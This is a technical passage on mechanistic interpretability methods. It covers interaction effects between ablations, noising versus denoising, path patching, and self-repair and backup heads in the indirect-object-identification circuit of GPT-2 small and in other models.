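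The sign of the interaction can also reverse. If the intact logit difference is 0, either ablation alone lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.119, and both together lower it to 0.018. The interaction is then about −0.28, which makes the same additive pathways look like a chain or an AND. A researcher who measures probabilities will therefore tend to find redundancy when the model is confident and dependence when it is unsure.

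The choice of scale has changed conclusions. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) measured how much the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL contribute to recalling facts at each token position. With the same prompts and patches, the relative weight of the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 when measured in probability and 1.22 when measured in logit difference.

All-or-nothing scores are worse because they can make independent pathways look dependent. Suppose a researcher gives the model 1 point for answering 95 to 36+59 and 0 for anything else. Removing the last-digit pathway, the magnitude pathway or both makes the answer wrong, so the score drops by 1 each time, as it would for an AND, even if the two pathways don't affect each other. A score that counts correct digits could instead give drops of 1, 1 and 2, which add up.

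Another option is to measure the effects in log-probability. For example, one pathway might determine the last digit of an answer and the other the tens digit, with each digit right one time in ten when its pathway is ablated. The probability of the right answer then falls from 1 to 0.1 after either ablation and to 0.01 after both. The interaction is −0.81 in probability but zero in log-probability, because each ablation divides the probability by ten.

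No scale will make the effects of every pair of parallel pathways additive. In Ameisen and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the last-digit and magnitude pathways both feed into features for sums ending in 95. If such a feature passes its threshold only with input from both pathways, it acts as an AND, and the interaction will be negative however separate the pathways are before they meet. A non-zero interaction is therefore not evidence against parallel pathways.

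### One component and the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed in June 2026 that interactions also affect experiments that patch only one component. Information can pass through the component or around it, so the component and its bypass act like two pathways. Each can carry its value from the clean or the corrupted prompt, which again gives four conditions.

Noising corrupts the component while the bypass stays clean. The resulting drop is called the natural indirect effect, or NIE. Denoising restores the component while the bypass stays corrupted, and the resulting gain is the pure indirect effect, or PIE. The difference between them is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call INT:

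NIE = PIE + INT

So noising and denoising differ because they test the same component with the rest of the model in different states. Three heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small show how large the difference can be. The figures are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, in units of logit difference, and the label 9.9 means layer 9, head 9.

| Head | PIE (denoising) | NIE (noising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
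| Name mover 9.9 | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| S-inhibition head 8.6 | −0.02 | 1.21 | +1.24 |
| Induction head 5.5 | 0.02 | 1.08 | +1.06 |

Restoring the name mover in a corrupted run (denoising) does much to recover the right name, but corrupting it in a clean run (noising) has little effect because other heads also supply the name. The S-inhibition and induction heads show the opposite pattern, because their signals about the repeated name help only when the heads that use those signals are also working from the clean prompt. The name mover therefore ranks first of all 144 heads under denoising and twelfth under noising, while the induction head ranks nineteenth and second, respectively.

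Vaidyanathan and colleagues also derive the size of the interaction:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in what the bypass carries. H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation, meaning how much the effect of one change depends on how much of the other has been applied. INT is zero if the component or its bypass does not change between the prompts. It is also zero if their effects on the score add in the later layers, as they do when those layers act linearly over the range of the patch.

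This explains why the two methods agree on some tasks and disagree on others. When the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, both changes are small, and the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small have a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.51 when the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names. The lowest correlation, 0.10, is for GPT-2 XL on the Greater-Than task, where the model must complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

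In a test of independence, effects may therefore add merely because the prompts are nearly the same. Additivity under such a small change does not predict what will happen when a researcher removes two whole pathways. Simple test models can mislead in the same way, since INT was practically zero throughout 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs.

### From single components to sets

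Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the drop from ablating a set of components together equals the sum of the single drops plus one interaction term for every subset of two or more components. For two components, this is the formula given above. Three components have three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million interactions, which is too many to measure, so researchers have to choose which groups to test.

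The sign of these interactions is easy to misread because INT and the pairwise interaction have opposite signs. Redundancy makes INT negative and the pairwise interaction positive. INT is a component's effect with the rest of the model clean minus its effect with the rest corrupted. The pairwise interaction is a component's effect with its partner ablated minus its effect with the partner intact. In the OR from the toy table, noising A has no effect and denoising it restores the full point, so INT is −1 and the pairwise interaction is +1.

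A negative INT also does not show which other component performs the same function. Among the backup name movers, head 10.10 has an INT of −0.37 but almost no interaction with the three name movers (−0.02), while head 10.2 has an INT of only −0.07 but an interaction of +0.26 with them.

The early MLP layers of GPT-2 small show redundancy in the Greater-Than task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the model by the average logit of the correct year endings minus the average logit of the others. Ablating MLP 1 lowered this score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. This positive interaction means that each layer matters more once the other is gone. Earlier work had described these layers mainly as a chain, which should give negative interactions. MLP 0 did interact negatively with each of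 the next three layers (−0.29 to −0.39), but MLP 2 also had a positive interaction with MLP 3 (+0.134). The signs were the same when the ablations used resampled values instead of averages.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interactions between the four S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit and the nine heads that supply them with information about the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, as expected for a chain, and ranged from −0.004 to −0.503. These results support the order that Wang and colleagues had already established by other means, but could not have established it alone, because a parallel AND would also produce negative interactions.

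A serial link can produce a positive interaction if one of the components harms the score. The S-inhibition heads influence the two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right name. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but only by 0.62 once S-inhibition head 8.6 has been ablated. Measured as a drop, the effect changes from −1.25 to −0.62, so the interaction is about +0.63. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions. The signs in the toy table therefore apply only when each pathway helps the answer.

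Some components help or harm depending on which others are active. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With the circuit intact, ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44. With the circuit ablated, removing them raised it by 1.08, because they now favoured the wrong name. The interaction between the two sets is −2.52. Unlike the interaction of 0.28 in the probability example, this one would remain under any change of scale that preserves the order of scores, because such a change can't turn a loss into a gain.

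### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Testing every pair of components takes too many runs in a large model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes comparing noising with denoising to classify the links into a component as AND, OR or ADDER gates. In an AND gate, the component affects the output only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own share.

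Noising one branch of an OR has no effect, and denoising one branch of an AND restores nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore label a link AND if only noising detects it, OR if only denoising detects it, and ADDER if both do.

Most methods for finding circuits use noising alone, so they tend to miss OR branches. The smallest circuit that reproduces a model's answers needs only one branch of each OR gate, so a search that favours small circuits may discard the others. The resulting diagram then contains one pathway where the model has two. The search order can affect which branch is kept. Chen and colleagues repeated one such search with 30 random seeds on the IOI task. Circuits of 1,000 links found by noising alone differed from each other by about 22 more links than circuits found with both noising and denoising.

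The labels were tested by removing one or two links into the same component of GPT-2 small. For links labelled AND, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For links labelled OR, removing one did little damage. For links labelled ADDER, removing two did much more damage than removing one. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, OR gates almost always joined attention heads with the same function, while AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

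This check supports the broad classification but does not test additivity precisely. Chen and colleagues measured damage by KL divergence, which compares the output probabilities before and after an intervention. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits, so two equal effects that add in logits produce about four times the divergence of one. The labels also depend on the noising and denoising circuits having similar sizes, because an ADDER link that falls below the cutoff for one of them gets the wrong label. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the two circuits cannot identify other kinds of gate, such as XOR, which requires exactly one of two inputs to be active.

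### Redundant causes that single ablations miss

Philosophers studied the OR problem, which they call overdetermination, long before language models existed. In an example Mueller uses, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if one throw were removed, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause.

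The same thing could happen in a network if either of two neurons can bring a third close to its maximum on its own, because removing one then changes little. Mueller recommends ablating a component when it is active and also injecting high activity when it is inactive, since the second test may reveal a redundant cause that the first misses.

In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, so Billy's has nothing left to break. Backup name movers are like Billy's rock, because their effect appears only once the regular name movers are ablated. Ablating the regular ones, by contrast, usually reveals at least part of their effect.

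Overdetermination and preemption can both produce the positive interaction of an OR. In overdetermination, the two pathways can run without influencing each other, whereas in preemption, the activity of one can suppress the other, either through a link between them or at the point where they meet. A positive interaction is therefore no better evidence than a negative one that neither pathway feeds the other.

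Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected most overlapping causes to be partly additive. The Greater-Than result is consistent with that expectation, because ablating either MLP layer alone still had a clear effect.

Researchers also use the word "redundancy" for the opposite result. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, ablated groups of related features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in cells. The effect of ablating two features together was about 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and for three features the ratio was about 0.59. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, reasoning that ablating a third feature adds little once two are gone. But a chain or an AND also produces a joint effect smaller than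 the sum. If the features were interchangeable, ablating any one of them should do little damage, and ablating them together should do much more.

### Interactions between groups in the IOI circuit

The most detailed group measurements come from *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026), which studies how to design interventions that reveal the effects of components and their interactions. Erramilli divided part of the IOI circuit into three groups (three name movers, eight backup name movers and two negative name movers) and ablated whole groups at once.

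On the original sentence template, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, which exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about 1.06. This excess is the interaction. If the model had initially preferred the right name by 1.5, the sum would predict that it still preferred that name after both ablations, but the measured joint effect would make it prefer the wrong one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found a similar excess for the same heads, but the effects roughly added up for a random set of equally many heads.

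The interaction between the name movers and the negative name movers was larger still. Averaged over eight prompt formats, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.304, and removing the negative name movers raised it by 2.270. If these effects added, removing both groups would raise it by 1.966, but it rose by only 0.136, which gives an interaction of +1.830. The negative name movers suppress names that other heads have already begun to copy, so they have much less to suppress once the name movers are gone. This positive interaction therefore comes from dependence rather than the redundancy found between name movers and backups.

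Pairwise interactions did not fully account for the effect of removing all three groups. Subtracting the three single drops and the three pairwise interactions from the joint drop left a three-way residual of 0.319 with mean ablation and 0.601 with zero ablation. So the interaction between two groups depends on whether the third is present, and a test of A and B with a third pathway intact may give a different result once that pathway is disabled.

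To test whether interactions also help predict the effects of new ablations, Erramilli removed 239 combinations of heads, fitted a model to some of them and predicted the rest. A model that only added up the effects of the three groups explained 75 per cent of the variation. Including the interaction between name movers and negative name movers raised this to 89 per cent, but including the one between name movers and backups raised it only to 77 per cent. Erramilli points out that an interaction that is strong when both groups are completely removed can still add little to predictions if few of the tested combinations remove nearly all of both. An experiment that removes only part of each pathway can therefore miss redundancy that a complete ablation would reveal.

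Whether effects add also depends on what the researcher ablates. In a small transformer compiled to detect "A followed by B", Erramilli found that an additive description was exact if it included the finished detector. A description that included only the detector's two inputs explained about half the variation, but adding the product of those inputs made it exact.

Effects can also add up when the parts lie in sequence. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Erramilli pushed the residual stream along directions that separate harmful from harmless requests, at eight layers from 5 to 26, and measured the model's tendency to refuse. Summing the effects of the pushes explained 98.3 per cent of the variation in new tests, and including all 28 pairwise interactions did not detectably improve the predictions. But a push at layer 5 passes through every later layer, including those where the other pushes act, so the additive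 result does not show that the eight directions are parallel pathways.

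## Path patching: testing whether one pathway feeds the other

Path patching changes only what one part of a model sends to another and leaves the sender's other effects in place. It can therefore distinguish a chain, in which one pathway feeds the other, from a parallel AND, in which the output needs both pathways but neither feeds the other. Adding up the effects of ablations cannot distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in their study of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

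### The procedure

The researcher needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a sender and a receiver. The sender might be one attention head. The receiver might be an input to a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes its logits. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save those too.
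3. Run the clean prompt again, but give the sender its corrupted value and freeze every other head at its clean value. Let the MLP layers recompute. Save the input that the receiver would now get, and discard the rest.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender left alone. Give the receiver the saved input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the change in the logit difference.

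The third run isolates the link, and the fourth shows whether it affects the answer. As with ablation, a test of independence should also record the receiver's activity.

Which components are frozen determines what counts as a direct link. Wang and colleagues freeze the other attention heads, so the sender can still affect the receiver through an MLP layer but not through another head. To test every route at once, the researcher also lets the heads in between recompute.

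Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the stream. The result is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output, so the researcher can treat the four copies as separate inputs:

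f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ writes, the researcher corrupts x₃ and keeps the other three copies clean. If the output stays the same, f₁ does not use f₀ on these prompts. Ablating f₀ would not answer this question, because it would also remove the term f₀(x₁), which goes directly to the output.

If the activity of two pathways rises and falls together, path patching can help to find out why:

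| Relation | Corrupting only A's direct links to B | Corrupting every route from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| A feeds B directly | B changes | B changes |
| A feeds B through other components | B stays the same | B changes |
| A and B only share a source | B stays the same | B stays the same |

As with ablation, the last row holds only if the researcher intervenes downstream of the shared source.

### Sequential and parallel links in the IOI circuit

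An attention head takes queries, keys and values as input. It compares the query at its current position with the key at each available position to determine where to attend, then copies the values from there. Path patching can target each kind of input separately.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the logits as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Corrupting the direct links from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the three name movers, caused large drops in the logit difference. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver, and four earlier heads stood out, the S-inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they corrupted the links from all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", which is the direct evidence that the two groups work in sequence.

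To find out what this link carries, the researchers replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with output from sentences that differed in the repeated name, its position or both. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77. The formula 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each signal is 1 in its original form and −1 when reversed, approximates the logit difference with an average error of 7 per cent of its original value. So the same four heads carry both signals, and the signals' effects on the logit difference are nearly additive.

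The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in the output of these heads, they got at least 88 per cent of the drop caused by altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position caused less than 8 per cent of that drop. A link between two groups of heads can be strong for one kind of information and almost absent for another.

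The three name movers are parallel only in the sense that each writes directly to the output. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are in the same layer, so neither can feed the other. Head 10.0 is one layer later and could read what they write. The test with the logits as receiver cannot detect this, because it freezes head 10.0 while measuring the direct effect of head 9.9. Wang and colleagues note that later name movers do depend on earlier ones. Measuring how much head 10.0 depends on 9.6 and 9.9 would require patching the links from them into 10.0.

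### A test for 36+59

The same procedure could test whether the last-digit and magnitude pathways for 36+59 feed each other. Unlike the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, this test can let the model recompute attention.

For the first direction, the senders are the features found only in the last-digit pathway, such as those for 6+9 and for sums ending in 5. The receivers are the features for a sum near 92 and those that combine the rough sizes. Features for sums ending in 95 belong to neither group, because both pathways feed them.

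Two corrupted prompts are useful. The sum 38+59=97 changes the last digit but keeps the carry, while 30+59=89 changes the last digit and removes the carry. The researcher sets the last-digit features to their values from one of these prompts, lets everything between them and the magnitude features recompute, and records the magnitude features. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt, replacing only the magnitude features with the recorded values. The output should be scored by the logit of 95 minus the logit of 85, which tests the tens digit.

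For the reverse direction, the senders are the features for rough size, set to their values from 16+59=75, which has the same last digits and carry as 36+59. The receivers are the features for 6+9 and for sums ending in 5, and the score is the logit of 95 minus the logit of 94.

The claim that neither pathway feeds the other fails if the receivers consistently shift more than they do after random changes of the same size to other features. For example, if values from 30+59 lowered the estimated sum into the eighties but values from 38+59 left it unchanged, the last-digit pathway would be supplying the carry.

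### When no effect does not mean no link

Testing only direct links can miss a strong dependence. The duplicate-token heads work at the second "John", and the name movers compute their queries at the end of the sentence. Only attention heads can move information between positions, so the duplicate-token heads can't affect those queries directly. A test of the direct link would show no effect, even though the duplicate-token heads strongly influence the name movers through the S-inhibition heads.

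Indirect routes also matter in simpler models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. In the standard account, the induction heads in the second layer rely on one previous-token head in the first layer and otherwise read the tokens directly. Keeping only these routes preserved 28.2 per cent of what the induction heads contribute to the model's predictions. Adding other routes, many of them through other first-layer heads, raised this to 73.5 per cent.

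Patching several inputs together can understate a connection if their effects have opposite signs. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0, which influence the S-inhibition heads through both their values and their keys, with opposite effects on the logit difference. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a layer erases information by writing roughly −x to a stream that already contains x. Corrupting either route changes the output, but corrupting both changes almost nothing. They treat such a pair as unimportant on the tested prompts, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that A sends nothing to B, so the routes need separate tests too. Effects can also cancel between prompts, which is a reason to average the absolute value of each change rather than the signed change.

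An influence may be spread over many weak links. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) looked for the IOI position signal in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They trained a search procedure to find one direction in a component's activity that would make the model choose the other name when patched. This worked in about 48 per cent of cases for the output of the whole attention layer but in none for any single head. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together reached less than 20 per cent. Part of the reason is that the score counts only complete switches to the other name, since Wang and colleagues could detect both heads with the logit difference. But the result still shows why researchers should patch all the links from A to B together as well as one at a time, because if the output depends on what most of the links carry, corrupting a minority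 of them has no effect.

Finally, the chosen prompts may not reveal the link. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. The model assigned a total probability of 88.1 per cent to numerical completions. Replacing the activity of head 5.6 or 6.1 with its value for a different number left this at about 88 per cent. Adding noise to the head's input lowered it to 82.5 per cent for head 5.6 and 83.9 per cent for head 6.1. The researchers speculate that these heads help to signal that the preceding token is a number, which stays true when one number replaces another. Similarly, path patching will miss a link that passes only the carry from the last digits to the tens if every clean and corrupted sum has a carry.

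### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, asked when experiments can determine the effect one variable has on another along chosen routes. In their example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. All of these except the headaches affect survival directly.

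Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, so it would need its value with AZT for the direct route and its value without AZT for the route through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes their story, it differs between the two routes. The same question about painkillers, unlike this one, can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

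Even perfect experiments cannot resolve the pneumonia case. Suppose two-thirds of patients get pneumonia with AZT and one-third without it. The drug might cause pneumonia in two-thirds and prevent it in the rest. Or it might cause pneumonia in one-third and make no difference to the others. Both possibilities give the same results in every trial, but they can imply different effects along the chosen routes. To tell them apart, researchers would need to observe the same patient, with the same hidden background, both with and without the drug. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) shows that the recanting witness also marks the point where two statistical approaches to mediation diverge.

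In a neural network, the experimenter can observe a feature's value under both the clean and the corrupted prompt, because the weights are known and the same network can process both prompts under identical conditions. If a feature for "36" feeds both addition pathways, the experimenter can save both values, then send the clean one to one pathway and the corrupted one to the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the result of path patching is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect, in a version without randomness.

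This solves the problem of estimating the effect but not of interpreting it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues observe that the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every patched component, which is how the interaction INT arises. A claim that A does not feed B is stronger if the link has no effect both when the rest of the model is clean and when it is corrupted. The split values can also put the network into a state that no single prompt would produce.

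### Patching single paths and separate positions

Patching one link still mixes several routes, because many earlier components influence what enters the link and many later ones read what comes out. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, follow a change along one complete path instead. For a path from a through b and c to d, they compute how a's output differs between the clean and corrupted inputs. They add only this difference to b's input and calculate how b's output changes:

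Δm_b = f_b(x_b + Δm_a) − f_b(x_b)

Here x_b is b's normal input, f_b is the function that b computes, and Δm_a is the change in a's output. They repeat the step for c and add the final change to d's input. Everything off the path stays at its clean value.

Because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend only partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. Their method recovered 97.5 per cent of the components in the IOI circuit but only 47.6 per cent of its links. On a public benchmark, it scored 2.24 for GPT-2 small on IOI, close to the best listed score of 2.30, but on the larger Qwen2.5 it scored 0.35, little better than a random circuit's 0.28. They assume that a complete path contributes no more than the partial path it extends. If the effects of a partial path's continuations cancel out, the search can discard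 them all. Single-path patching is therefore better for locating a known dependence than for showing that none exists.

A related difficulty is that two paths may enter the same MLP layer, whose output is not the sum of its responses to each. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the output into a response to the attention heads, a response to the rest of the stream and a compensation term for the remainder, so that they can remove one path's share and leave the other's in place. But the compensation term contains any effect the two inputs have only in combination, and their paths do not include it. Two pathways that interact inside an MLP layer could therefore look more separate than they are.

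Errors can also arise because many automatic methods give a link one score for the whole prompt, so a positive effect at one token can cancel a negative effect at another. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked the links for IOI in GPT-2 small twice, once allowing cancellation between positions and once preventing it. The top 1 per cent of links differed by 17.1 per cent between the two rankings, compared with 3.9 per cent between rankings made by the same method on different samples of prompts.

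Their own method scores each link separately at each position, including links that carry information between positions. When prompts differ in length, it groups tokens by their role in the sentence. On the Greater-Than task, the circuits it found matched the model about as well as earlier circuits did, but used orders of magnitude fewer links. The method estimates effects from gradients instead of patching every link, so the important links it finds still need to be confirmed by patching. In 36+59, the last-digit features could influence the magnitude features one way at "59" and the opposite way at "=", which is a reason to test the two positions separately.

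### Patches that activate a dormant pathway

The errors so far mostly hide a link, but patching can also create one. This can happen when researchers patch a feature, because a feature is usually a direction within a component's activity rather than a whole component. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units have activity (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 × the first unit + 2 × the second + 1 × the third. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, which means it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the signal to the output.

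If we now patch from the input 5 into a run on the input 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, the hidden activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if we had changed the input to 5, although the unit that normally carries the signal still has the value 1. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the patch transferred it to the dormant unit.

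Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction in the layer 8 MLP that would reverse the IOI position signal. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, but patching the entire MLP layer increased the logit difference by 8 per cent. The MLP has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of its activity dimensions have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. The same removal had little impact on a direction in the residual stream, whose effect was 140.7 per cent before and 127.5 per cent after.

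Wu and colleagues, who include developers of the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real representations often overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so a real representation can fail the check. They apply the check to the toy network's third unit, which does carry the signal. After they remove the ignored part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

This result depends on the direction's length. Removing the ignored part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened version. If it is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. They expect rescaling to make the failure worse, but in this example rescaling removes the failure. Their broader objection still holds in another form, because the misleading direction also passes after rescaling. This network has only one output,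 so both directions reduce to the same one and the check cannot distinguish them.

Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels in the toy network are partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden units turns the misleading direction into the genuine one. They argue that this does not apply to GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components usually share a signal, so one that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. The logit difference is more relevant to a test of independence, because even a partial influence would contradict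 the claim that A does not feed B. But patching the direction and patching the whole MLP have effects of opposite sign, which is good evidence that the model does not normally use this route for the position signal. Researchers who patch features should therefore also patch the whole component.

The MLP patch also produced activity outside the normal range. Before the patch, the MLP's output along the direction that steers the name movers differed little between the two orders of names. After the patch, the difference was large and reversed. Other intervention methods have this problem too, and Grant, Han and colleagues address it in a 2026 paper, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite that paper, along with the work on dormant pathways, as tracing puzzling results to how researchers construct interventions.

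To reduce the risk, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use one corrupted prompt for all the routes they alter. Suppose three components compute the same quantity and a later one averages them. The model could produce the resulting average naturally if all three receive values from the same corrupted prompt, but perhaps not if each receives values from a different one. In the addition test, researchers can also check whether the patched magnitude features stay within their range over ordinary sums. If they don't, the shift is weak evidence that the last-digit pathway normally feeds them.

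## How compensation after ablation misleads

Without its three name movers, GPT-2 small still clearly prefers "Mary" in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. When an answer survives the loss of pathway A like this, it does not prove that a second pathway, B, was computing the answer independently, for two reasons.

When pathway B preserves a model's answer after a researcher ablates pathway A, one error is to assume that B was already doing this work in the intact model. B may have contributed little until A was gone, which would mean the intact model relied on one pathway rather than two. The other error is to treat the preserved answer as evidence that the pathways are independent. If ablating A changes B's output, then information from A normally reaches B, and the answer is robust because of that link.

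Suppose A adds 3 points to the score and B adds 1, for a total of 4. If neither feeds the other and their contributions add, ablating A should leave a score of 1. If the model still scores 3, a change downstream of A has added 2 points. That change could be in B, in a third component, or in how the model scales its output.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem in 2022 when they ablated the name movers and most of the model's preference for the right name survived. They looked at each remaining head's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the logits without passing through later layers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recount that eight heads counted as backups because their direct effect after the ablation exceeded a 2 per cent threshold, but only four of them behaved much like name movers. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation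 came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards the network for working without them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that compensation can occur without dropout. They tested Chinchilla 7B, which DeepMind had trained without dropout, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token with the drop in that logit after ablating the layer. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it should be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers.

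Two changes in later layers explained the gap. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

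McGrath and colleagues illustrate the two changes with an output y = x + f, where x is an early contribution and f is a later component's response to it. If f is always −x, it cancels x, and y is 0 whether or not x is ablated. If f is 0 when x has its normal value and takes that value when x is ablated, y doesn't change either. Ablating x therefore has no effect on y in either case, even though x normally supplies all of y in the second case and contributes nothing overall in the first. In both cases f depends on x, so the two components are not parallel.

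### Normalisation and neurons that oppose earlier heads

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text rather than whole layers on selected prompts. They measured self-repair as the direct effect lost by ablating a head minus the resulting drop in the logit. If an ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair after ablating many of the later-layer heads in several model families. The repair was incomplete on average but varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the ablation.

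Part of the repair came from normalisation. Before the final matrix computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the length of the stream's vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to S′ and the model scales up everything that remains. If no later component responds, the change in the logit is

change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

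The first term offsets some of the loss. Even a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 widens a 10-point gap between two logits by 0.2. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91 per cent of cases when the head's output was replaced with resampled values, 99 per cent with means and 100 per cent with zeros. Across models, rescaling offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to obtain it.

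Normalisation matters for a test of independence because it can increase B's contribution to the logits when B's output has not changed at all.

Another part of the repair came from neurons that oppose earlier heads. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases, but the neurons involved differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

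They also describe an experiment suggesting that the backup name movers really do take over. When they gave these heads the residual stream from earlier in the network, which the name movers normally read, the backups began to copy names. So the backups can copy names, but something written to the stream between that earlier point and the backups normally prevents it. If the name movers write that signal, the backups depend on them.

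### Ranking components by growth

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, gives a procedure for finding backup heads. The researcher chooses a primary set of heads, such as the three name movers, then ablates each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once in the model without the primary set. The head's score is how much larger its effect is in the second case. This score resembles the interaction between the head and the primary set, but the effect is the squared size of the change in all the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities, so the method doesn't require the right answer.

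In the IOI task, the intact logit difference was 2.57, and zero ablation lowered it as follows:

| Ablated heads | Sum of single-head drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

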